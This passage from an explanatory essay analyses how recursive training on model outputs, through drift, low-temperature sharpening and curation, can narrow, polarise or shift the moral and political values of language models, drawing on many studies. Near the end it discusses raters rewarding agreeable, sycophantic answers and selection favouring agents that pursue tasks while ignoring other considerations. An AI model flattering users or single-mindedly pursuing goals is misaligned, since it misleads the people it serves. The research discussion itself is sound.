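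Gilestro reproduced each departure by adding a single setting to the Wright-Fisher model. For the sequence networks, this was a mutation rate, which moves a little probability in every generation towards the learner's prior, or what it tends to infer before the data settle the question. For the image generator, it was a sampling temperature below 1. With mutation, a lost view can return and no view takes over completely. With a low temperature, the 10% view has less than a 10% chance of winning, and mild leanings can become fixed verdicts. The 10% figure is best treated as a baseline for measuring a real model's bias.

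Mutation also makes tail loss harder to detect. A network that gives every item a little probability may seem to have kept all the rare ones, even if their frequencies are badly wrong. Researchers should therefore compare a view's current frequency with its original one, not just check whether it still appears.

These networks were small, and Gilestro's study used language models mainly to test what happens when developers merge models. The results therefore do not establish what direction a large language model's bias would take on moral questions. Gilestro reports that AI models wrote the code, performed the analyses and drafted the paper under the author's direction, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

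### A steady share of real data

Borkar also analyses what happens when a fixed fraction of every sample comes from the original source. The models then no longer converge on one answer, even if that fraction is tiny. Their distribution keeps fluctuating from generation to generation, but its long-run average equals the original distribution. A view with a 10% share in the original might have 3% in one generation and 18% in another, and still average 10% in the long run. Borkar calls this "degeneration" to distinguish it from collapse, since any one model is a noisier estimate of the original distribution than a fresh sample would be.

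Gilestro calculates the size of the fluctuations for the Wright-Fisher model. Let variety be the probability that two random answers differ. If each generation adds m real answers to a much larger number of copied ones, variety settles at about

2m / (2m + 1)

of its original level. One real answer per generation preserves two thirds of the variety and ten preserve 95%, whether the copied answers number two hundred or two million. It follows that the share of a 10% view has a long-run standard deviation of about 17 percentage points with one real answer per generation, 6.5 points with ten and 2 points with a hundred.

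This measure mostly reflects common answers, and rare views need far more data. A sample of 10,000 real answers still misses a one-in-10,000 view about 37% of the time. The real answers must also be on the same topic as the rare views they are meant to preserve. Gilestro simulated 1,000 items divided into ten topics. About half of a topic's rare items survived when all the real data came from that topic, compared with 7% when the same amount of data was spread across all ten.

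Keeping the old data also helps because a growing pool averages out more of the noise. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a bell curve refitted to a pool of data that grows each generation. If every new batch includes a fixed fraction of real data, the curve converges on the true one, even if the fraction is tiny and nobody knows which data are real. In Borkar's model, the noise never averages out because only the latest N samples are kept.

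The real fraction can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. With batches of equal size, the sum of (real fraction in batch t)/t over all batches must be infinite. A fraction that falls as 1/ln t meets this condition, but 1/√t falls too fast. Convergence can take very long, though, and once more than half of each batch is synthetic, it slows as the synthetic share rises.

Even without new real data, accumulation keeps the centre close to its starting point. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the centre's variance never exceeds 2/n times the original variance, where n is the number of real samples at the start. With 100 real samples, the limit is 2% of the original variance, compared with 100% when each generation replaces the data and divides by M. Since developers usually keep old data, this is a strong reason to expect little drift in a model's average opinion. It is weaker evidence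 about rare views, because a bell curve is defined only by its mean and spread, and we can't tell from those whether a particular 2% view has survived.

### What random copying leaves out

The 50-question example assumes that the answers are independent, but people's opinions tend to cluster. Suppose that the same 10% of writers give all 50 minority answers, and that each generation copies whole outlooks instead of separate answers. Then 90% of lines end with no minority answers and 10% end with all 50. The average is still five, but no line ends near it. If the minority's outlook follows from one principle, such as never telling a lie, then one line in ten ends with a model that a short rule describes. Drift would only have removed the alternatives to that rule, which the minority writers already followed.

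In random copying, each answer is also a separate item, whereas a language model generalizes from one context to another. Riis demonstrates one consequence with a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it, fitted to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and then retrained on its own output for ten generations. As rare word pairs vanished, the model relied more often on a shorter context, and its prose became more generic even though nobody had selected for that. The experiment concerns wording, so it doesn't show whether a model that has lost rare moral cases would similarly turn to the most common verdict, or instead to some broad principle.

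Drift has no direction, but people and automatic filters also select which outputs to keep, and their choices can push values the same way in every generation. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) analyse a process that discards unequal portions of the two tails before each round of training. The trait's average then moves by a steady amount each generation while its variance stabilises, so the whole distribution shifts instead of shrinking to a random point. Larger samples weaken drift but not this push, so with millions of outputs per generation, even a slight preference for one answer can matter more than chance.

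## When likely outputs are favoured, mild leanings become fixed verdicts

Random copying leaves every view's expected share unchanged, but developers seldom copy at random. They often sample at a temperature below 1 because this improves the quality of the text, though it also reduces its diversity, as *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) notes. One round of such sampling barely changes a mild leaning, but many generations of it turn the leaning into a near-certain verdict.

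### Repeated sharpening

Suppose that each new model still copies the frequencies in its sample exactly, but that the sampling temperature is T instead of 1. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) both analyse loops in which a temperature function reshapes the model's probabilities in every round. With the usual function, an answer's probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). The second round raises that result to the power 1/T again, which gives p^(1/T²). After n generations,

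pₙ ∝ p^((1/T)ⁿ).

Suppose a model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. At a sampling temperature of 0.8, each generation raises the previous ratio to the power of 1.25. After one generation the ratio is 1.5^1.25, or 1.66, and the split is 62/38. After five, the exponent on the original ratio is 3.05 and the split is 78/22. After ten, the exponent is 9.31 and the split is about 98/2, the same as sampling the first model once at a temperature of 0.11. After fifteen, only about one answer in 100,000 is "no".

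A weaker leaning takes longer to become nearly fixed, but even a 51/49 split passes 99/1 in 22 generations at a temperature (T) of 0.8. At the same temperature, a 60/40 split takes eleven generations and a 90/10 split takes four. A temperature closer to 1 causes a longer delay. At T = 0.95, the 60/40 split needs about 44 generations to reach even 98/2.

Under random copying, 28 in 100 lines of models would end up always answering "it depends" to the question about lying to save a life. With sharpening and large samples, every line ends up always answering "yes", the majority view, and so holds an ordinary position with extreme certainty. The models don't necessarily care more about saving lives than before, because answer frequencies show only how strong a preference is relative to the randomness in the answers.

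Chance still matters when opinion is almost evenly divided. In a sample of 100 answers, a 51% share typically varies by about five points at random, so either side can take the lead, and sharpening then enlarges that lead.

Fresh human answers can stop this process well short of certainty. If a fifth of each generation's data comes from people who split 60/40, and the rest from the previous model at a temperature of 0.8, the model settles at about 80/20. If half the data comes from people, it settles at about 63/37.

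Wording can also decide which answer sharpening favours. Suppose a model spreads its "yes" answers evenly over 50 phrasings, each with a probability of 1.4%, but answers "it depends" 28% of the time, always in the same words. "It depends" is then the most likely single text, and sharpening whole texts at T = 0.5 raises its share to 88%. Real systems sharpen one token at a time, so "yes" still wins if all those answers open with that word, but "it depends" wins if they open in fifty different ways. Sharpening could therefore make a model bland even on a question where most of its answers originally took a side.

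### The same effect in one round

Preference training can sharpen a leaning this much in a single round. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the training rewards a model for the kind they prefer. A penalty, whose strength is β, discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that, with two possible answers, the best-scoring model gives each a probability proportional to

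p₀ × q^(1/β),

where p₀ is the starting model's probability for that answer and q is the share of people who prefer it. With β at 0.1 or 0.01, this raises people's preferences to the 10th or 100th power. If the starting model is evenly split and 60% of people prefer "yes", a β of 0.1 produces a model that says "yes" 98% of the time. Ten generations of sampling at T = 0.8 had much the same effect.

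A larger β avoids the high exponent but keeps the starting model's leaning. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) warns of "preference collapse" when that leaning is very strong. For example, if the starting model gives one answer 99% of the time and 60% of people prefer the other, at β = 1 the trained model still gives the first answer 98.5% of the time.

These formulas describe an ideal optimum, but real models don't always become narrow. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that some models' answers vary more than the data they are supposed to match.

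### The most common answer and the average answer

On a polarized question, the mode can lie at one end of the scale while the mean lies near a position that few people hold. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) uses a 2020 survey in which about 6,500 Americans chose among positions on abortion law. About 10% would never permit abortion, 23% would permit it only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger, 14% would also permit it for other clearly established needs, and 50% would always leave the choice to the woman. The rest chose "other" or gave no answer. If we score the four positions from 1 to 4, the mode is 4 and the mean is 3.1, close to the third position, which only 14% hold.

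A model that moved towards the mean would adopt this third position. Repeated sharpening would instead lead to the fourth, at the end of the scale, which the model would choose 99.9% of the time after ten generations at T = 0.8. On the same survey's question about unauthorized immigrants, however, 55% of people chose a compromise, in which immigrants could qualify for citizenship if they met certain conditions. The mean was also close to that option, so sharpening would make the model rigidly favour a moderate policy.

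Li and colleagues suggest that a model might favour the most common view, even with no change in temperature, if training rewards it for matching the opinion of a person whose views it can't observe. If a share pᵢ of people hold view i and the model gives that view with probability qᵢ, its chance of a match is the sum of pᵢqᵢ, which is highest when the model always gives the most common view. In the abortion data, always giving the most common answer in a person's demographic group would match 56% of people, compared with 44% for answering in proportion to the group's opinions.

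This argument fits training that rewards correct guesses better than it fits ordinary next-word training. Next-word training penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text, and that penalty is lowest when the model reproduces the true proportions. A reward for correct guesses is highest when the model always picks the most likely answer.

Asking a model for the average opinion does not reliably produce the mean either. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) had models rate how much harm claims could do to particular groups, first as men, then as women, then from an average or neutral standpoint. On several contentious topics, the "average" ratings fell outside what any mix of the same model's simulated men and women could produce. Mistral Large failed this test on every contentious topic and with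 every version of the prompt.

### Moral dilemmas

Existing models show some of the narrowness expected from sharpening. The evidence comes from studies that compared individual models with people. Unlike experiments on political drift, these studies did not retrain a model on its own answers, so they cannot show that generations of training caused the narrowness.

The Moral Machine was an online experiment that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, gave similar dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, all now old models. Each model chose between two outcomes in 10,000 to 50,000 randomly generated scenarios. Takemoto calculated how much each attribute, such as age or species, changed a group's chance of survival, averaged over everything else. Most of the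 models leaned the same way as people on the main questions, such as sparing humans over pets, but GPT-4's leanings were often stronger. Takemoto suggested that models may make "more uncompromising decisions", possibly because training rewards confident predictions.

A larger study, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), covered 52 models. People's preference for humans over pets scores 0.6, which means they spare the humans about 80% of the time. The GPT-4 models scored above 0.9, which means they spared the humans at least 95% of the time.

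If GPT-4 had only sharpened human preferences, one exponent should account for all its scores. Moving from 80/20 to 95/5 takes an exponent of about 2.1, equivalent to a temperature of 0.47. The third column of the table applies this exponent to people's other preferences.

| Preference | People | People's preference after sharpening | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.9 | Above 0.9 |
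| Larger group over smaller | 0.6 | 0.9 | Above 0.9 |
| Law-abiding over law-breaking | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

Sharpening fits the first three rows. It underestimates the preferences for women and pedestrians, and it can't explain the last row, because raising a ratio to a power never changes which option is preferred. Other models also differ from people in ways that sharpening doesn't predict. Most GPT-4o models had a weaker preference for saving the young than people do (0.2 against 0.5), and Claude 3 Opus favoured passengers over pedestrians. Something besides sharpening, perhaps the choice of training examples, must have changed the direction of these preferences.

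The comparison is also between a single model and a population of people. A human score of 0.6 could come from people who each waver, or from a population in which 80% always save the humans and 20% always save the pets. In the second case, GPT-4 would be no more rigid than any one person. The scores show that a population of GPT-4 copies would disagree less than people do, which matters if those copies generate the next model's training data.

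A model can resemble people overall and still exaggerate their preferences. The GPT-4 models were among the closest to human preferences overall, and *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models match those preferences more closely, even after allowing for model family and reasoning ability.

A model's stated principle may also differ from the rule it follows. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 to explain its choices, it often answered that fewer people would die. It gave this reason even when the two groups were the same size or when it had chosen to save the smaller one.

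### Simulated survey respondents

Surveys allow a closer comparison because researchers know how much real people disagree. Li and colleagues described 395 kinds of American voter to GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models, specifying sex, race, education and religion, and asked each simulated voter the abortion and immigration questions. They used the probabilities the models assigned to each answer, so sampling temperature had no effect. On abortion, GPT-4 assigned more than 95% probability to one answer for 80% of these personas, while only 40% of the corresponding groups of real people were that close to unanimous. On immigration, the figures were nearly 100% and 30%.

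The real gap may be even wider, because the survey split about 6,500 respondents into 395 groups, some of them very small, and a group of one is always unanimous. But the effect varies between models. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, gave near-unanimous answers on abortion for only 30% of personas.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested whether the way a model is asked affects the spread of its answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans, whom they divided into twenty groups by race, gender and ideology. In one version, the model played a single member of a group and answered each question twenty times. The standard deviation of its answers was on average 0.423 lower than that of the real answers. In the other version, the model estimated directly how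 the whole group would answer, and the standard deviation was only 0.042 too high.

The model could therefore describe disagreement it did not reproduce when it answered as one person. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites a similar mismatch for coin flips: models can describe the odds, but their own flips don't match them. Synthetic training data usually consists of answers a model generated one at a time, so a new model could learn the narrow range of opinion even though its predecessor could describe the wider one.

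### Caricature

Narrow answers need not make a simulated population uniform. They can also make each group uniform while driving the groups apart. To separate these effects, statisticians divide the variance of people's answers into two parts:

total variance = variance between groups + variance within groups.

The between-group part measures how far the groups' averages lie from the overall average, and the within-group part measures disagreement among members of the same group. The paper's measure, η² (eta-squared), is the between-group part divided by the total. It is 0 if knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answer and 1 if it is enough to predict it exactly.

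Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group support a policy. If support counts as 1 and opposition as 0, the variance is 0.01 between the groups and 0.24 within them, so η², the between-group share of the total, is 4%. If a line of models then sharpens each group's answers for ten generations at a temperature of 0.8, support becomes 98% in one group and 2% in the other. Overall opinion is still evenly divided, so the total variance is still 0.25, but η² has risen to 91%. A researcher who looked only at the pooled answers would see no loss of variety.

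If 60% of one group and 70% of the other support the policy, the same process brings both close to 100% and shrinks the gap from ten points to about two. Sharpening therefore widens the gap between groups whose majorities disagree and narrows it between groups whose majorities agree.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured η² for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models. Using an American survey and a 63-country survey, they asked the models to answer for about 100 real respondents per question, based on details such as age, education and politics. One question asked whether everyone is better off if men work outside the home and women look after the family. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's answers to it, but 60–69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% of the variation among people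 and up to 67% in the models.

These are the most dramatic examples. When prompts asked for a single answer, the median excess in η² was between 3 and 14 percentage points, depending on the model and survey. Sonnet 4.6 also widened the differences between group averages, with a median gap 2.3 times the real one in the American survey and 2.5 times in the international survey. Sonnet, the more capable model, exaggerated group differences more than the smaller Haiku. Chen and colleagues call the result a "caricature" of the real population, as opposed to a blurred copy.

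Neumann and colleagues found that models simulating men and women sometimes exaggerated the gap between their views and sometimes shrank it. On claims about abortion, the two sexes' ratings differed by 2.09 points in a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, more than among real people, and by 0.07 points in GPT-4, less than among real people. GPT-4, Llama 3, Mistral and Titan all shrank the gender gap on the most divisive topics. Men and women may share a majority view more often than liberals and conservatives do, which would make models more likely to shrink the gap, but the study didn't test this explanation.

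### Moderate averages that hide strong positions

A model can get a moderate score by answering every political question neutrally, or by taking firmly liberal positions on half the questions and firmly conservative ones on the rest. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, examined 43 models' positions on individual issues as well as their overall scores. Mistral Large took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. The models' conservative positions only partly offset their liberal ones, since every model fell on the Democratic side overall on a survey of 46 policy questions. About half of the models' positions on single issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

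To measure consistency, the team scored each conservative answer +1 and each liberal one −1, then calculated the variance of each respondent's answers. The average variance was 0.60 for models and 0.61 for strong partisans, while the median voter's was 0.79. A variance of 0.60 means about 37 or 38 of the 46 answers fell on the same side, and 0.79 means about 33 or 34 did. The models were more consistent than most voters, but far from following a single ideology.

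On bills and court cases, the models sided with each party's usual position almost equally often, perhaps because the descriptions seldom revealed which side was liberal. The mix of liberal and conservative answers may therefore reflect confusion as well as opposing convictions. The team also set the temperature to zero, so a model that leaned 55/45 towards a policy would support it every time. We can't tell from its one-word answers whether the leaning was mild or strong.

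Open-ended conversations show a similar pattern. The team took 1,019 political questions that users had asked ChatGPT and put them to five other models, and a panel of three language models judged the answers. In the 883 cases where all three judges gave a valid verdict, 81% of the original answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were neutral, and liberal answers exceeded conservative ones by 6 percentage points. Grok 4.1 Fast had a similar liberal lead of 7 points, but only 66% of its answers were neutral, and it gave both more liberal and more conservative answers. The judges often disagreed, so small differences deserve little weight.

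Training may make a model's values simpler as well as more certain. In three model families, Aldahoul and colleagues compared base models, which had learned only to predict text, with versions later trained to follow instructions. The base models mixed liberal and conservative answers at least as much as the median voter, whereas the tuned versions were as consistent as strong partisans. Knowing that a model leaned left would therefore help more in predicting its answer on a new issue if the model was tuned. This would bring its values slightly closer to something a short rule could describe. However, the comparison was exploratory, and a base model that answered partly at random would also look inconsistent.

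### How much depends on the prompt

Some of the missing disagreement comes from the instructions. Chen and colleagues asked models to predict, from a profile alone, how a "specific person" would answer. A sensible forecaster would always name the most common answer for people with that profile. When the team asked for the probability of each answer instead, the models reproduced the overall distribution of opinion in the American survey much more accurately, as in the experiment by Gong and colleagues. But their answers still depended too much on group membership. Sonnet's median excess in η² on that survey was 10 percentage points when asked for probabilities and 8 when asked for a single answer. Asking for a best guess can therefore explain much of the missing variety, but not the exaggerated differences between groups.

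Changes in wording have smaller effects. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of the Claude models' answers to the American survey, and rewriting the profile as a sentence changed about 9%. Running the same prompt again changed 1–3%. When Aldahoul and colleagues either reworded their instructions or removed the role of a voter, agreement with the original answers averaged about 0.7 in each case, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wording is therefore unlikely to account for the models' general political leanings, though it can change individual answers.

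Simulated respondents are also weak evidence of a model's own values, because the model is estimating what someone else would say. Even as estimates, the answers can be certain but unstable. Li and colleagues combined GPT-4's answers for simulated voters, weighting each group by its share of the population. When the descriptions gave sex, race and education, the dominant answer on abortion was to leave the choice to the woman. When they also gave religion, the dominant answer became to allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger, although recording people's religion in a real survey could not change the overall result.

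## When outputs are selected, values move towards what the selector rewards

Sharpening favours whatever is already common, but people and automatic filters can also keep rare outputs. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it also learns the tastes of Midjourney's users.

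### Keep one output in K

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a loop of this kind. In each round, the current model generates K outputs and a selector keeps one. The chance of keeping output x is proportional to e^r(x), where the reward r(x) measures how strongly the selector favours x. After many such choices, developers train the next model on the kept outputs, and it reproduces their frequencies exactly. If K is 2 and one output's reward is 0.5 higher than the other's, the selector keeps the higher-reward output 62% of the time.

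The share of output x then changes from one generation to the next as follows:

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × average of [K e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + sum of e^r over the K − 1 rivals)].

The average is over all the rivals that the model might generate. The factor in brackets is always below K, so a selector who chooses between two outputs can at most double an output's share in one round. When K is large, the rivals' total hardly varies and the rule becomes simpler:

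pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r under pₜ).

After t rounds, an output's share is proportional to p₀(x)e^(t·r(x)), where p₀ is the original distribution.

This process can reverse a majority, which sharpening can't do. Suppose selectors slightly prefer the answer "never" to the question about lying to save a life, giving it a reward 0.5 higher than either of the other answers. With large K, "never" grows from 2% of answers to 53% after eight rounds and 99.8% after twenty. So a rare view won't necessarily be lost if selectors like it.

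The large-K formula also describes preference training, in which β is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of selection give the same result as one run of preference training with β = 1/t, so ten rounds correspond to a β of 0.1. Selection has this effect even when nobody writes down a reward or shows the model rejected outputs, such as when people repost the outputs they like and developers train on those posts.

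### Reward rises until there is nothing left to choose

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / e^r*,

where r* is the highest reward among the outputs that the original model could produce. Progress is fastest when outputs differ most in how much selectors like them. As the better outputs take over, these differences shrink, until every remaining output has the reward r* and the variance of the reward is zero.

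Even when the variance in reward is zero, the final model can still produce different outputs, because it keeps all the top-scoring ones in their original proportions. If selectors care only about a position and like fifty phrasings of it equally, all fifty survive. If they like boldness in either direction, two opposite extremes can survive together, at least until one disappears by chance.

### One starting point, two outcomes

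Suppose we score a model's answers about lying for strictness, x, from −2 (any lie is acceptable) to 2 (every lie is wrong). Half of the answers score 0, which means "it depends". One group of selectors likes strictness and gives a reward of 0.5x. Another group dislikes strong positions of either kind and gives −0.5x². The table shows how selection by each group changes the same model when K is large.

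| Strictness of answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Reward 0.5x, after one round | 1.7% | 11.0% | 45.2% | 29.8% | 12.3% |
| Reward 0.5x, after ten rounds | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2.6% | 97.3% |
| Reward −0.5x², after one round | 0.9% | 16.0% | 66.1% | 16.0% | 0.9% |
| Reward −0.5x², after ten rounds | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.5% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

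Output entropy falls from 1.86 bits to 0.18 bits with the first reward and 0.05 bits with the second. Both models lose nearly all their variety, but one model's answers condemn every lie and the other's are always "it depends". The loss of diversity therefore doesn't show whether a model's values have become extreme or bland, because that depends on the shape of the reward.

The strict model may not be willing to give up anything for honesty, because the selectors judged only what it said. But selection could raise goal intensity directly if selectors rewarded signs of it. For example, developers who keep only the runs in which an agent finished its task favour persistence, and might also favour agents that ignore other considerations.

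### Values outside the original range

Ferbach and colleagues prove convergence only to the best outputs that the original model could already produce. Selectors who reward strictness would score an answer with x = 3 above any in the table, but the original model never produces one, and multiplying a probability of zero by any factor leaves it at zero.

A learner that generalizes can move beyond the range of the original answers. Suppose that each new model fits a bell curve to the selected answers instead of copying their frequencies, and that the curve starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.8, as in the table's top row. Selection multiplies the curve by e^(0.5x), which raises its mean by half its variance and leaves the variance unchanged. The mean rises by 0.4 in each round and reaches 4 after ten rounds, twice the highest value at the start. With the reward −0.5x², the mean stays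 at 0 and the variance shrinks to 0.09 after ten rounds.

Whether selection can produce values that nobody expressed at the start depends on what the learner infers from the selected examples. The selection theorem does not determine whether a network trained on increasingly strict answers would extrapolate to even stricter ones or stop at the strictest it has seen.

### When original data stays in the mix

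Adding fresh original data weakens the effect of selection but doesn't remove it. If half of each round's data comes from the original distribution in the table, the model selected for strictness settles with about 25% of its answers at 2, instead of nearly all of them. With the other reward, about 63% of answers settle at 0.

Ferbach and colleagues observed a similar effect in an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was the probability that a classifier assigned to "aeroplane", the model collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in its own answer, whatever the class. The mix of classes still became more and more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When two thirds of the training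 data were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose. A filter that selects confident moral answers could likewise favour one side of a dispute if that side's defenders usually sound more certain.

Without selection, keeping the original data in a growing pool holds a model's average opinion close to its starting point, but this offers less protection when outputs are selected. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) add a filter that accepts only the outputs nearest to some target. The filter represents institutions such as hospitals, which can check synthetic data only against their own limited records. For a model that fits a bell curve, they prove that the mean converges to the target and the variance vanishes even if the original data is kept, because each new batch leans towards the target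 and dilutes the original data further. The proof assumes that the model starts reasonably near the target, and the later stages are slow because the variance falls only as a power of the number of rounds. The target can be anywhere, so the model would become bland if the filter were built from typical answers and unusual if it were built from an unusual institution's records.

### Selectors who disagree

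A single reward is a strong assumption, because people want different things from a model. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, let each selection use one reward with probability q and a competing reward otherwise. When K is large, an output's share changes by the weighted average of the two factors:

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × [q e^r₁(x)/Z₁ + (1 − q) e^r₂(x)/Z₂],

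where Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of e^r₁ and e^r₂ under the current model. They prove that the model can then settle on a stable mixture, with some outputs that satisfy each reward, even without any original data.

The proof requires that the original model already produces outputs that score near the top on each reward, and that these two groups do not overlap. All other outputs must lose share in every round, and outputs that one reward favours must score much lower on the other. Let Δ be this gap in reward, assumed equal for both groups, and let κ = e^(−Δ). If the top group for r₁ is exactly the set of outputs with the maximum reward, its final share lies between (q − κ)/(1 − κ) and q/(1 − κ). Both bounds approach q as the gap grows.

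In the lying example, suppose half of the selections reward strictness with 0.5x and the other half reward permissiveness with −0.5x. The two ends differ in reward by 2, so κ is 0.135 and each end's final share must lie between 42% and 58%. By symmetry, it is 50%. After ten rounds, 81% of the answers are already at −2 or 2, and "it depends" has fallen from 50% to 5%. Competing rewards preserve variety here by replacing a moderate majority with two extreme camps.

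If the selectors will accept a compromise, selection can favour the middle instead of the extremes. Suppose two groups of selectors each have an ideal strictness, and the reward falls by half the squared distance from it. If the ideals are −2 and 2, the ends of the scale gain most in each round. If they are −1 and 1, the middle gains most, because both groups find it tolerable, and the model ends up always saying "it depends". Falahati and colleagues saw this switch in simulations with two clusters of outputs, where the mixture collapsed to a compromise once the preferred points were less than about two units apart. They also retrained GPT-2, a small language model, with two competing targets for answer length, and the lengths stayed more varied when the targets were further apart.

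Answers preferred by a small minority of selectors can still disappear. When selectors who want permissive answers make 30% of the selections, these answers settle at about 24%. When they make less than about 12%, the answers vanish. Falahati and colleagues found a higher threshold in an experiment on CIFAR-10 images. With two rewards used equally often, the entropy of the image classes was 1.6 bits. When one of the rewards governed only 30% of selections, entropy was about 0.05 bits, no higher than with a single reward. With five equally frequent rewards, it was 2.4 bits. A developer who adds a few dissenting raters may therefore fail to protect rare views.

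Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, study a milder form of disagreement, in which raters share one reward but random personal taste also affects each judgement. When K is large, an output's success depends on the average of e^score over these tastes, which can favour divisive outputs. For an answer that scores 2 half the time and −2 the other half, this average is 3.8, compared with 1 for an answer that always scores 0. So disagreement among raters doesn't automatically reward inoffensive answers. The effect requires tastes to vary more for some outputs than for others. The model also draws a separate taste for each candidate, as if a different person had scored each one.

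Zhao and colleagues also show that without original data, a small change in the reward can alter the final model completely. If two answers differ in reward by only 0.01, the one with the higher reward eventually replaces the other, though its share takes about 460 rounds to rise from 50% to 99%. Adding enough original data guarantees a stable end state. When raters choose among K outputs, the guarantee requires original data to make up more than 1 − 1/K of each round's training set, which is more than 75% when they choose among four.

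Some selectors may be trying to do harm. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. They prove that genuine users' reward still rises as long as the outputs the saboteurs favour also tend to please genuine users. If the two groups' rewards are negatively correlated, the guarantee fails, and adding original data does not restore it. Sabotage can still fail without the guarantee. In the lying example, saboteurs who make 10% of the selections have no lasting effect, although their reward is the exact opposite of everyone else's.

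### When more selection backfires

When two models learn from each other, more human selection can move a model further from what people want, as Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) show in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*. The theorems about a single model suggest that more selection always brings it closer. In the paper's example, one model writes captions for images and the other makes images from captions. Extra selection directly raises the captions' score by 1 unit but also lowers another trait of the captions by 1 unit. The image model learns from these captions and influences the caption model in turn, and through this feedback the drop in the other trait lowers the score by 1.5 units. The score therefore falls by 0.5 units overall, which leaves the caption model further from what its raters want.

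Simple retraining would not bring the two models to this calculated equilibrium, because with the example's values, part of any deviation from it grows by 64% each time it passes through both models. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues that did settle, when the models influenced each other strongly, more selection for one raised its own score but lowered the other's. They also report that more selection did not consistently help in experiments with image generators and with small language models that summarised and paraphrased text.

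*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie et al., 2026) assumes that raters change too, gradually coming to like whatever the model usually produces. Without original data, any distinct output can then become the only one left if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's answers and people's tastes. Raters might come to prefer caution or strictness, for example, depending on which they mostly see. Whether the model becomes bland or extreme would then depend on its history as well as on what people originally wanted. With enough original data in each round, the model and its raters reach the same end state wherever they start.

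### What raters and filters reward

Agreement with the user is the best-studied trait that raters may favour. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes earlier research that found people more often prefer answers that match a user's views. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured this tendency in three collections of human comparisons. They had a language model grade each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, then checked whether people had preferred the more agreeable answer.

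The preference for agreeable answers was weak. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters in five countries to capture diverse values. In the remaining comparisons, the largest group in every dataset, both answers were equally agreeable.

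Even a weak preference can add up over generations. When the two answers in HH-RLHF differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. If half of a model's answers are the more agreeable kind at the start, ten rounds of choosing between pairs at that rate raise their share to 86%. At the lower rate in Community Alignment, the share reaches 62%. These figures assume that agreeableness itself causes the preference, but agreeable answers may also be better in other ways. Agreement is often correct, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found clear preferences for it when users' factual claims were valid.

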